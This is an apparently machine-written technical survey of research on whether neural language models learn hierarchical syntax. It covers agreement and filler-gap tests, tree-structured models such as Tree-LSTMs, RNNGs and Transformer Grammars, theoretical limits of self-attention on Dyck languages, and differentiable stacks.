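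A high overall score on BLiMP doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned hierarchical rules. Some pairs, such as "those chair" and "those chairs", can be judged from neighboring words alone, so a model can get them right without knowing anything about phrases. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Scores for individual constructions, like those in the 2018 minimal pairs, are better evidence of whether a model has learned linear or hierarchical rules.

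Another problem is that most tests of agreement use a short list of hand-picked verbs. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) expanded the list and found that models performed poorly on verbs that were unlikely in the sentence. But when the researchers weighted each verb by how likely the model was to produce it, the chance of a correct form was high. A model can therefore write grammatical text without having a rule that covers every verb.

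### Passing a test with word pairs

A model that uses only simple word statistics can sometimes pass a test that seems to require knowledge of sentence structure. In 2005, Reali and Christiansen reported that a model based on pairs of neighboring words, trained on speech to children, nearly always preferred correct questions like "Is the boy who is crying hurt?" to incorrect ones like "Is the boy who crying is hurt?" If that result holds, forming questions would require no knowledge of phrases.

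Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that this success depended on a coincidence in English. "Who is" is common largely because of questions like "Who is that?", where "who" is a question word rather than the start of a relative clause. The pair "who crying" is rare, so the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability for a reason unrelated to the rule. It did badly on other kinds of relative clause, where the coincidence did not help.

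The constructed minimal pairs contain a similar accident. The word-count model scored 60% on "ever" across a relative clause, better than the LSTM, because the correct sentences happened to contain more frequent word pairs at one point. It scored only 6% on the simple sentences because there the incorrect sentences had the more frequent pairs. On agreement across phrases and clauses it scored about 50%, so a high score there needs more than counts of short sequences. Running a word-count model alongside a neural one is a simple way to find out which parts of a test can be solved with such counts.

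### Filler-gap dependencies and islands

The strongest disagreement about what flat models have learned concerns words like "what" and "who". In "I know what the dog found yesterday", "what" is the filler, and the empty place after "found", where an object would normally stand, is the gap. A filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler, which gives four combinations:

| | With a gap | Without a gap |
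|---|---|---|
| With a filler | I know what the dog found yesterday. | ✗ I know what the dog found the bone yesterday. |
| Without a filler | ✗ I know that the dog found yesterday. | I know that the dog found the bone yesterday. |

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy used such sets to test language models by measuring surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high when the word is unexpected. If a model has learned the dependency, a filler should lower its surprisal at a gap and raise its surprisal at an ordinary object in the same position.

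The distance between filler and gap can be long, but certain phrases, called islands, block the link. A relative clause is an island, so "What did you meet the girl who found?" is ungrammatical. If a model has learned these constraints, a filler should not raise the probability it gives to a gap inside an island. Wilcox and colleagues found that flat models, both LSTMs and transformers, learned the basic dependency and many of the island constraints. They argued that a learner can acquire these constraints from text without inborn knowledge of them.

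Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in 2024 that the models had not learned the full pattern. They tested exceptions to the constraints, including parasitic gaps. A gap inside a subject is normally impossible, so "I know which senator the rumors about annoyed Mary" is ungrammatical. A second gap after the verb makes the sentence acceptable to many speakers, as in "I know which senator the rumors about annoyed," where "which senator" fills both gaps.

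Models trained on roughly as much language as a child receives did not handle such sentences adequately. When the researchers added examples of the exceptions to the training data, one model improved considerably. They tentatively concluded that ordinary text contains too little evidence for the pattern, and that people who know it must therefore have brought something more to learning.

The improvement also shows that the failure did not come from a limit on what the network can represent. It is harder to say which bias the models lacked. A learner could expect every rule to refer to phrases and still not know that a second gap makes the first acceptable. Parasitic gaps are therefore evidence against the claim that flat models learn everything people know about these sentences, but they don't show that the missing bias is a preference for hierarchical rules.

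According to Futrell and Mahowald, early results on filler-gap dependencies led to challenges and then to better tests. They give more weight to experiments that change a model's internal representations than to scores, because these experiments begin to explain why a model gives its answer.

### From a high score to a bias

If a flat model chooses the right verb form despite several attractors, in nonsense sentences and with a range of verbs, it has learned something close to the hierarchical rule. Gulordava and colleagues concluded that text contains enough information for a network to learn some syntax without an explicit bias towards syntax. This is evidence against the claim that such learning requires built-in trees, at least for agreement.

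But the text did contain evidence against the linear rule. About one in six of Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia examples had at least one noun between the subject and the verb, and whenever that noun differed from the subject in number (an "attractor"), the sentence contradicted the rule. When they trained the network only on examples with intervening nouns, its error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though it had fewer training examples. A learner with a mild preference for the nearest noun could still reach a high score if the text contained enough counterexamples.

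In the filtered-Wikipedia experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the English models that had first seen sentences favoring the hierarchical rule scored 70% on MultiBLiMP, and those that had never seen such sentences scored 61%. All the models had the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training text.

Low scores are ambiguous too. The Italian LSTMs failed on nested sentences because they had too few units to store two grammatical numbers at once, not because they were biased toward the nearest noun. To measure a model's bias, researchers have to control the evidence in its training text, as the 2026 benchmark PoSH-Bench does.

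## Tree-structured and flat models compared

Training two models on the same text rules out the text as the cause of a difference in their scores. The cause may be their architecture, but it may also be their size or tuning. On the artificial sentences of McCoy and colleagues, the Tree-GRU with correct parse trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and no flat network did. Since 2015, researchers have made similar comparisons on ordinary language, first with sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers for use in another task, and then with language models.

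A tree could help a network for three reasons. If the tree is correct, it shows which words form phrases. It also changes the computation, because the network builds large phrases by repeating the operation it uses for small ones. Finally, it can shorten the path that information travels. In a balanced tree over 16 words, every word is four merges from the top, while in a recurrent network, information from the first word passes through 15 further updates. Only the first reason requires the tree to match the sentence's syntax.

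### How a Tree-LSTM combines words

Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, extended the LSTM to trees. An ordinary LSTM updates its state from one earlier state. A Tree-LSTM computes the state of a phrase from the states of all its parts. Suppose a phrase has two parts, with hidden states h₁ and h₂ and cell states c₁ and c₂:

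| Formula | What it computes |
|---|---|
| i = σ(A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + a) | gate on new information |
| f₁ = σ(B₁₁h₁ + B₁₂h₂ + b) | gate on the left part's cell state |
| f₂ = σ(B₂₁h₁ + B₂₂h₂ + b) | gate on the right part's cell state |
| o = σ(D₁h₁ + D₂h₂ + d) | gate on the output |
| u = tanh(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e) | new information |
| c = i u + f₁ c₁ + f₂ c₂ | the phrase's cell state |
| h = o tanh(c) | the phrase's hidden state |

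The capital letters are learned matrices, and a, b, d and e are learned vectors. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. The last two rows multiply vectors number by number.

The separate gates f₁ and f₂ let the network keep more of one part than the other. When it merges "the" with "donkey", it could set f₁ near 0 and f₂ near 1, so that the phrase's state holds mostly information about "donkey". The network then uses the same matrices to merge this phrase with "on". If every node of the tree has only one child, the equations reduce to those of an ordinary LSTM.

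Tai and colleagues also built a version for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and have no nodes for phrases. Because a word can have any number of dependents, this version sums their hidden states before computing most of the gates, but it computes a separate forget gate for each dependent.

They compared these networks with LSTMs that had almost the same number of weights. One task was to classify the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews, and the other was to predict how closely related in meaning people would rate two sentences.

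| Encoder | Sentiment, five classes | Sentiment, two classes | Relatedness (correlation with ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 46.4% | 84.9% | 0.853 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 49.1% | 87.5% | 0.857 |
| Tree-LSTM, phrase-structure trees | 51.0% | 88.0% | 0.858 |
| Tree-LSTM, dependency trees | 48.4% | 85.7% | 0.868 |

A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence from both ends, removed more than half of the best tree model's advantage on sentiment. The type of tree also mattered. Dependency trees did best on relatedness but fell behind the bidirectional LSTM on sentiment, where they also had fewer labeled phrases to learn from. Tai and colleagues suggest that dependency trees helped on relatedness because they are more compact, which puts the words closer to the top of the tree.

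### Which tasks gain from trees

Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, trained tree and sequence models in the same way on a wider range of tasks. These are the results for their LSTM versions:

| Task | Tree LSTM | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two nouns | 76.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Matching a question to its answer | 55.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
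| Sentiment, with labels only for whole sentences | 77.4% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Relation between clauses in a document | 56.4% | 56.3% | 57.5% |

Tree models beat both kinds of LSTM only on the first task, where the network has to identify, for example, that the kitchen is part of the apartment in "My apartment has a pretty large kitchen." The two nouns in such sentences can be far apart, and Li and colleagues think the tree helps because it brings them together early in the computation.

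They also looked for a simpler way to get the benefit of trees on the movie reviews. They split each sentence at its punctuation marks, encoded the pieces separately with a bidirectional LSTM, and combined the results with another LSTM. This network did about as well as the Tree-LSTM on the five-class task, scoring 50.7% compared with 50.4%, while a bidirectional LSTM that read the sentence whole scored 49.8%. In "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot", splitting at the comma reduces the number of steps between the word "simple" and the final prediction from 12 to 8.

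The researchers trained every model by the same procedure to make the comparison fair, but they acknowledge as a limitation that a procedure that suits one architecture may not suit another. They also used mostly single-layer networks.

### A language in which the brackets decide the meaning

*Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (Bowman, Manning and Potts, 2015) uses a task that can't be solved from a few words, whereas the sentiment of a review often can be guessed that way. The task uses an artificial language with six symbols, p₁ to p₆, that stand for statements, and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". The meaning of a formula depends on its brackets, so "not (p₁ and p₂)" differs from "(not p₁) and p₂". The network takes two formulas as input and predicts which of seven logical relations, such as equivalence or contradiction, holds between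 them.

The brackets determined which symbols the tree-structured networks merged first, while the LSTM received them as extra words. All the models were trained on short formulas and tested on formulas with up to 12 connectives, so memorizing patterns would not have been enough.

When the training formulas had at most four connectives, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the test formulas had five. The largest drop for a tree-structured network was 4.4 points. With training formulas of up to six connectives, the LSTM's accuracy fell by only 3 points when the test formulas went past that limit. This LSTM, trained on 160,000 pairs, did better on long formulas than the best tree-structured network trained on 62,000 pairs with up to three connectives. With equal data, however, the LSTM's overall accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 98.4% to 98.9% for the tree-structured networks.

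The flat network could learn to use nested structure, but it needed more data and more complex examples to do so as well as the tree-structured network. We would expect this if the networks differed in bias rather than capacity. The language also favors trees, because its brackets are always correct and always matter.

### Trees with no linguistic content

None of these experiments tested whether the correct tree was better than an arbitrary one. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced parse trees with trees that contain no syntactic information. A balanced tree splits the sentence in half, then each half in half, and so on. A right-branching tree adds one word at a time from right to left. The table gives results for four of their ten tasks, each averaged over five runs.

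| Tree | Relation between nouns | Inference | Translation | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a parser | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
| None (bidirectional LSTM) | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

The first two columns show accuracy in percent, and the other two show BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the output's wording matches a reference text. The tree-structured networks in this table had a bidirectional LSTM underneath, which gave each word some context before the merging began. Without that layer, the parser's trees again had no consistent advantage over the trivial ones.

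To find out why balanced trees work, Shi and colleagues generated random trees and varied how often a split fell in the middle of a group of words. More splits in the middle make a shallower tree, and shallower trees generally gave better results on all three tasks. Right-branching trees are deep, but they put the first words of the sentence nearest the top. This arrangement suits translation, where the model writes its output from left to right and an early error spoils what follows.

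Given these results, shorter paths are the most likely source of the gains on such tasks, but correct trees can still help on others. On sentences where the hierarchical and linear rules give different answers, the Tree-GRU of McCoy and colleagues followed the hierarchical rule only when it was given correct trees. Classifying news articles by topic, one of the ten tasks here, doesn't require a network to choose between such rules.

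### Networks that choose their own trees

A network that builds its own trees might find ones that suit the task better than a linguist's. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, examined two such networks. The more successful one, ST-Gumbel, starts with the words, tries merging every neighboring pair, scores the results and keeps the best merge. It repeats this until one representation remains. It is trained only on whether its answers are right in natural language inference, the task that HANS was later built to probe.

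On MNLI, ST-Gumbel's best run reached 69.5% accuracy. An ordinary LSTM reached 69.1%, a Tree-LSTM with a parser's trees 68.2%, and the same Tree-LSTM with random trees 68.0%. Using a parser's trees instead of random ones therefore raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The trees that ST-Gumbel produced did not resemble syntactic parses. Compared with the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text that linguists parsed by hand, they scored an F1 of 19.0, while random trees scored 21.3. The network often merged the first two words of a sentence whatever they were, which produced "phrases" such as "Kings frequently". Different runs also produced different trees. The second network, RL-SPINN, ended up adding one word at a time from the left, which makes it roughly an ordinary recurrent network.

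ST-Gumbel's trees were shallower than the parser's, with words an average of 4.1 steps from the top rather than 5.7. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees make learning easier because each word passes through fewer layers. But MNLI is a poor test of whether correct trees help, since models can score well on it by using surface cues.

### A language model that builds phrases as it writes

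A correct tree is more useful to a syntactic language model, because the model predicts the tree along with the words. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used model of this type, the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG). It produces a sentence by opening phrases, writing words and closing phrases. It keeps unfinished material on a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the end.

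The model takes 11 actions to process "The hungry cat meows." In the table, S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. Square brackets mark a finished phrase, and dots separate the items on the stack.

| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Open S | (S |
| 2. Open NP | (S · (NP |
| 3. Write "The" | (S · (NP · The |
| 4. Write "hungry" | (S · (NP · The · hungry |
| 5. Write "cat" | (S · (NP · The · hungry · cat |
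| 6. Close NP | (S · [The hungry cat] |
| 7. Open VP | (S · [The hungry cat] · (VP |
| 8. Write "meows" | (S · [The hungry cat] · (VP · meows |
| 9. Close VP | (S · [The hungry cat] · [meows] |
| 10. Write "." | (S · [The hungry cat] · [meows] · . |
| 11. Close S | [The hungry cat meows.] |

Closing a phrase is the step that makes the model tree-structured. At action 6, the network takes "The", "hungry" and "cat" off the stack and replaces them with a single vector, which a small bidirectional LSTM computes from the label NP and the three words. When the model chooses the verb, the subject is one item on the stack, however many words it contains.

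The probability of a sentence x together with a tree y is the product of the probabilities of the actions a₁, a₂ and so on:

p(x, y) = Πₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

To get the probability of the sentence alone, one would have to add up p(x, y) over every possible tree, and there are too many. Dyer and colleagues estimate the sum from N trees sampled from a separate parser:

p(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(x, yₙ) / q(yₙ | x)

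where q(yₙ | x) is the probability that the parser gives to the sampled tree yₙ. Dividing by it corrects for the parser's tendency to propose some trees more often than others.

The recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) was trained on the roughly 950,000 words of parsed English in the Penn Treebank's training section, and on a Chinese collection of similar size. It had a lower (better) perplexity on new English text than an LSTM, 105.2 compared with 113.4. The gap was wider in Chinese, 148.5 compared with 207.3.

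These figures are corrected, because an error in the original program made the network drop the last part of every phrase, so that the vector for "the hungry cat" contained no "cat". Fixing the error raised the model's parsing F1 from 92.4 to 93.3 and improved its perplexity in Chinese, but in English the faulty version had slightly lower perplexity (102.4). Perplexity is evidently a poor measure of whether a model represents phrases properly, and tests of grammar are more informative.

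### Agreement with several attractors

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues ran such a test in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018), using the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. They first tested how well a flat model could do if it was larger and better tuned. The table shows the share of verbs each language model got wrong.

| Language model | No attractors | One | Two | Three | Four |
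|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 2.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| LSTM, 150 units | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| LSTM, 350 units | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| LSTM that reads letters, 1,800 units | 1.2% | 5.5% | 11.8% | 20.4% | 27.8% |

Larger models did much better on hard sentences but only slightly better on easy ones. Size does not fully explain the earlier model's errors, though. The language model of Linzen and colleagues got 32.6% of the sentences with one attractor wrong, four times as many as the new model with the same 50 units. Kuncoro and colleagues also re-ran the large Google model and measured an 8% error rate with one attractor, far lower than in the 2016 study. Much of the apparent failure of flat language models on this test was therefore not due to their lack of tree structure.

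The network that reads letters has to carry the subject's number over many more steps than the best word-based LSTM, and it did about twice as badly when there were three or four attractors. Distance itself therefore makes the task harder for an LSTM.

The team then trained RNNGs on the same sentences, with trees from an automatic parser, and searched the same range of settings as for the LSTMs. Over ten runs, the RNNG averaged 7.8% errors with three attractors and 8.9% with four, compared with 9.6% and 14.1% for the best LSTM. With zero or one attractor, the RNNG did slightly worse than the LSTM. Sentences with three or more attractors make up only 0.23% of the test set, so the RNNG's advantage on them would barely affect an overall score.

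Kuncoro and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same trees, written out as brackets and labels, to separate the information in the trees from the way the RNNG uses them. Unlike the RNNG, this LSTM never merged a finished phrase into one vector. On sentences with several attractors, it did no better than an LSTM that saw only words. Correct trees alone were not enough, as was also the case for McCoy and colleagues' bracketed GRU.

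Merging a phrase also shortens the path, so this control can't show whether the merging itself or the shorter path explains the gain. Just before the verb in "The flowers in the vase are blooming", the RNNG's stack holds three items, while the bracket-reading LSTM has read 15 symbols. The same team also built a bottom-up RNNG, which labels a phrase only once all its parts are finished and so keeps fewer items on its stack (7.4 on average, compared with 12.3). If short paths were all that mattered, it should have made the fewest errors. With four attractors, it averaged 9.7% errors, slightly but significantly more (in the statistical sense) than the 8.9% of the original, top-down version. Both beat the LSTM by a wide margin, so merging phrases accounts for most of the gain, but labeling a phrase before writing it seems to help a little as well.

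The parser built the trees from whole sentences, including the verb, which could have given the RNNG a hint. The researchers repeated the test on a sample of sentences, using trees built only from the words before the verb. The RNNG's error rate did not increase, and with five attractors it fell from 12% to 8.2%.

### Architecture against amount of text

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) used 34 sets of tests, which are now part of a collection called SyntaxGym. Besides agreement, the tests cover reflexive pronouns, words like "ever", filler-gap dependencies, center embedding and several other constructions.

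Most of the tests are stricter than a single minimal pair. One uses sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home." A reader takes "kicked" as the main verb and stumbles at "found". There are four versions of the beginning:

| | Short clause | Full clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous verb | The child kicked in the chaos found … | The child who was kicked in the chaos found … |
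| Unambiguous verb | The child forgotten in the chaos found … | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found … |

To pass, a model must assign lower surprisal to "found" when "forgotten" replaces "kicked" in the short clause, and also when "who was" is added before "kicked". Changing the verb must also affect that surprisal less when "who was" is present. A model that only treats "forgotten" as a more likely word will not meet all three conditions. Guessing would score about 25% across the whole collection.

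The team trained LSTMs, ON-LSTMs, RNNGs and GPT-2 models from scratch on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. Scores differed much more between architectures than between amounts of text. The LSTM had the lowest average score of the neural models. One model trained with parse trees matched a flat recurrent model trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

The models again ranked differently on perplexity. The RNNG had a higher (worse) perplexity on newspaper text than the LSTM at every corpus size (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest corpus). Part of this gap may come from the method for estimating the RNNG's probabilities, which considers only the most promising trees and so misses some of each sentence's probability.

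The comparison uses the same training data for each model but does not match their size or tuning. The RNNGs had between 1.5 and 1.7 times as many weights as the LSTMs. GPT-2 had 124 million weights even on the smallest corpus, where the LSTM had 13 million. The researchers did little tuning beyond the settings published for each model. The RNNG's trees also came from a parser trained on hand-parsed sentences, and the token counts do not include this extra help.

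GPT-2 also complicates the case for trees. It is a flat model, yet some of the transformers in the study scored as well as one trained on about 200 times as much text. A tree was therefore not the only way to make up for what the LSTM lacked.

### Recurrence, attention and trees in transformers

In an earlier study, *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) compared LSTMs with networks built only from attention, using the agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues and the logical language of Bowman and colleagues. The LSTMs did better on both tasks and generalized better to logical formulas longer than those in training. Hu and colleagues found that the transformer did better than the LSTM on a broader set of tests, using a much larger transformer. Neither kind of network has a built-in tree, so these studies show how much flat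 models can differ on tests of structure.

Attention lets a transformer draw on any earlier word directly, so it has less need for the shorter paths that a tree provides. If trees still help it, the reason is more likely the information in them or the way the network computes with them.

*Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adapts the RNNG to transformers by performing its merging step with ordinary attention. The model generates words and brackets in one sequence, and a mask controls which positions each position can attend to. When a phrase closes, one position attends only to the parts of that phrase and combines them into a single vector. Later positions can attend to this vector but not to the words inside the phrase.

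The masked transformer predicted single sentences better than a transformer of the same kind trained only on words, and it did better on tests of syntax. On SyntaxGym, however, a transformer that processed and generated the brackets without the mask had much of the same advantage. Kuncoro and colleagues got a different result with LSTMs, possibly because extra brackets push words further apart for an LSTM but hardly matter to a network that can attend to any position. The mask hurt performance on whole documents, because each finished sentence was available only as one vector when the model processed later sentences.

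A tree-planted transformer uses trees in training and then does without them. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), who introduced it in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, count the branches that separate each pair of words in the parse tree. From these counts they compute target attention weights, which are higher for words that are close together in the tree. Training then minimizes

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (mismatch between attention and target)

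where λ sets how much the trees count. The finished model is an ordinary transformer that reads and writes only words. On SyntaxGym it outperformed both a transformer without this training and several syntactic language models that build trees explicitly. That is the clearest sign so far that correct trees can help as information alone, with no change to the shape of the computation.

Transformers that must find their own trees have done less well. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, studied a model whose attention is designed to group neighboring words into phrases without parsed data. After the model was trained on a large amount of text, its groups bore little resemblance to meaningful phrases. It was at most slightly better than similar transformers at detecting errors that depend on phrase structure. Earlier results for ST-Gumbel and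 the ON-LSTM were similar.

Models that score higher on broad tests of syntax also do not necessarily generalize better from sparse evidence. In 2026, Yang and colleagues, who built PoSH-Bench, added three kinds of bias to language models, two of them specific to language. The biases substantially improved general syntactic scores but did not consistently help on the constructions for which children supposedly lack evidence.

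### What trees cost

Hand-parsed text is scarce. The standard English training set has about 40,000 sentences, so larger experiments rely on automatic parsers, which make mistakes and work less well on text unlike their training data. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) avoids parsed data by treating the tree as unknown. A second network proposes trees for each sentence, while the RNNG learns to generate the sentence and its tree together. These trees have no labels and only two branches at each node, and the model has to learn to parse while learning to predict words.

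Trees also slow training down. A flat network performs the same operations in the same order on every sentence, so a graphics processor can handle many sentences at once. In a tree-structured network, the order depends on each sentence's parse, which makes sentences harder to process together. An RNNG also needs 11 actions to generate "The hungry cat meows.", which has only four words and a period. To estimate the probability of a sentence, Dyer and colleagues had to score many trees for it, whereas a flat model needs a single pass. A tree-planted transformer avoids this extra work once it is trained, but it still needs parsed text for training.

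Flat models don't need parse trees, so they can be trained on more text more easily. GPT-2 XL, a flat transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, had the highest average score in Hu and colleagues' study. The RNNGs were trained on at most 42 million tokens, so the study can't show whether their advantage over flat recurrent models would last with as much data as GPT-2 XL had.

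## Weaker ways of favoring hierarchy

Tree-structured models need a parse of every training sentence. A weaker way to favor hierarchy is to give a model a component suited to nested phrases, or train it on nested data first, and then let it find the phrases itself. If a transformer can already represent nesting, this help only changes which rule it tends to learn. Otherwise, the transformer needs more capacity.

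### Balanced brackets

Theorists usually study nesting with Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of balanced brackets. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, Dyck-2 has two, and so on. The string "([])()" belongs to Dyck-2, but "([)]" does not, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. Three productions generate all of Dyck-2:

X → ( X ) X, or X → [ X ] X, or X → nothing

Nested brackets pair up like subjects and verbs in a sentence with center embedding. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the plural "keys" needs a plural verb and the singular "man" needs a singular one. If round brackets stand for plural and square brackets for singular, "keys … man … holds … are" becomes "([])". Predicting the right closing bracket is then the same problem as predicting the right verb form.

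The depth at a given point is the number of brackets still open there. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be made from a Dyck language by restricting word order and relabeling symbols. A model that can't handle Dyck languages therefore can't handle context-free grammars in general.

### What self-attention can represent

The first proofs were discouraging. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, and soft attention, where each head spreads its weight over all positions. Real transformers use soft attention.

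Hahn showed that, for any hard-attention transformer, fixing a small share of the input symbols in the right way makes them capture nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. In a long string of brackets, most of the symbols that determine whether it is balanced no longer affect the output, so the transformer must get some strings wrong.

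The proof for soft attention instead relies on the fact that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the transformer's final representation by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But in Dyck-2, changing one opening bracket from round to square can change which closing bracket must come next. As strings get longer, the transformer becomes less able to tell the two cases apart, and its loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

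These limits matter less for ordinary sentences. Hahn points out that they apply to very long inputs, and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that makes no errors. The soft-attention proof also assumes that the network responds smoothly to small changes, but real transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each representation and can magnify small differences. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used layer normalization to get around a related limit. Their task was to judge whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, where changing any one symbol reverses the answer. They built a transformer that is always right, and with layer normalization they could bring its loss as close to zero as they liked.

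### Nesting of limited depth

People rarely embed clauses more than three deep, so a model of human language may not need unlimited nesting. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a transformer with two layers can generate any Dyck language whose depth has a fixed limit. The first layer works out the depth at each position by attending equally to all the brackets so far, counting +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. That is the bracket to close next:

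| Bracket just read | String so far | Depth | Second layer attends to | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ( | ) |
| [ | ([ | 2 | [ | ] |
| ] | ([] | 1 | ( | ) |
| [ | ([][ | 2 | the second [ | ] |

Trained transformers can learn solutions of this kind. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) had already found attention patterns compatible with this matching in networks given a special symbol at the start of each string. Those networks reached only 59% accuracy on long Dyck-2 strings, and the ones without the start symbol failed completely.

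Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets, with eight bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of ten. Networks with at least two layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on new strings of the same lengths. On strings of up to 1,400 brackets, they stayed near-perfect only if the researchers encoded each position as a single number that grows along the string; two standard encodings failed. On Wikipedia text, however, the single-number encoding did worse, with a validation loss of 1.55 compared with 1.31 for a standard encoding.

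Brackets are much simpler than a grammar with noun phrases and verb phrases. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore studied context-free grammars in which no phrase can contain another of its own kind and every tree has the same depth d. They constructed a transformer with d attention blocks, followed by 5d + 7 simpler layers, that predicts which words can come next. Each block identifies the phrases at one level of the tree, starting from the words. A finite-state machine could need exponentially many states in d.

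The construction has a separate attention head for every possible tree shape, and real text has a great many shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight for a collection like the Penn Treebank. Their proof also sets the weights by hand, so it shows that a solution exists but not that training would find it.

### The cost of unlimited nesting

With no limit on nesting depth, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognize every context-free language, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) calculated how much looping (running the same layers repeatedly) and padding (adding blank symbols to the input as working space) would be enough to do so. The table gives these amounts for an input of N words, leaving out constant factors, and the padding for a sentence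 of 20 words.

| Type of language | Loops | Padding | Padding for 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | log N | N⁶ | 64,000,000 |
| At most one tree per string | (log N)² | N³ | 8,000 |
| At most one tree per string, and at most one nonterminal on the right of each production | log N | N² | 400 |

A few loops can be enough because any parse tree can be cut into two parts of roughly similar size, and each part cut again, until only single words remain. The places to cut aren't given in advance, so the network needs the padding to check many possibilities at once. Ambiguity accounts for much of the padding. Some English sentences, such as "The boy saw the man with binoculars", have several trees, and a grammar that allows all of them falls in the row that needs the most padding.

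None of these limits explains why transformers so often move the first auxiliary, since the sentences in that task are short and some plain transformers do learn the hierarchical rule.

### A stack that a network can learn to use

Many parsing algorithms rely on a stack, the kind of list that RNNGs use for unfinished phrases. A program can push an item onto the top, pop the top item off, or leave the stack unchanged (a no-op). To check a string of brackets, it pushes each opening bracket and pops it on reaching the matching closing bracket. A stack suits nested phrases because the last phrase to open must be the first to close.

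An ordinary stack doesn't work well inside a neural network because training depends on small changes to the weights having small effects, and an action such as pushing an item onto the stack either happens or doesn't. A differentiable stack solves this by performing every possible action at once, each to some degree. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) traces the idea of giving networks a stack to the early 1990s.

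A widely used version is the superposition stack of Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*. At each word the network produces a new item and three probabilities, for push, no-op and pop. It works out what the stack would look like after each action, then averages the three results:

new stack = p(push) × pushed stack + p(no-op) × old stack + p(pop) × popped stack

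Suppose the stack holds 0.5 on top and 0.2 below it, and the new item is 0.9. (In practice the items are vectors, and the same calculation applies to each of their values.) The network gives push a probability of 0.7, no-op 0.2 and pop 0.1.

| Place in stack | After push | After no-op | After pop | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.75 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.39 |
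| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 + 0 + 0 = 0.14 |

The network then reads the top value, 0.75. If a higher value would have led to a better prediction, training can raise the probability of push slightly, which moves the top value towards 0.9. The network can therefore learn when to push or pop without labels for those actions.

Joulin and Mikolov tested recurrent networks with such stacks on simple counting patterns, such as a run of a's followed by twice as many b's. They trained the networks on runs of fewer than 20 a's and tested them on runs of up to 60. The network with stacks handled every length, while an LSTM handled 75% of them and a simple recurrent network 23%. In one example, the network pushed onto two stacks for each "a", then emptied the first during the first half of the b's and the second during the other half, which let it predict when the b's would end.

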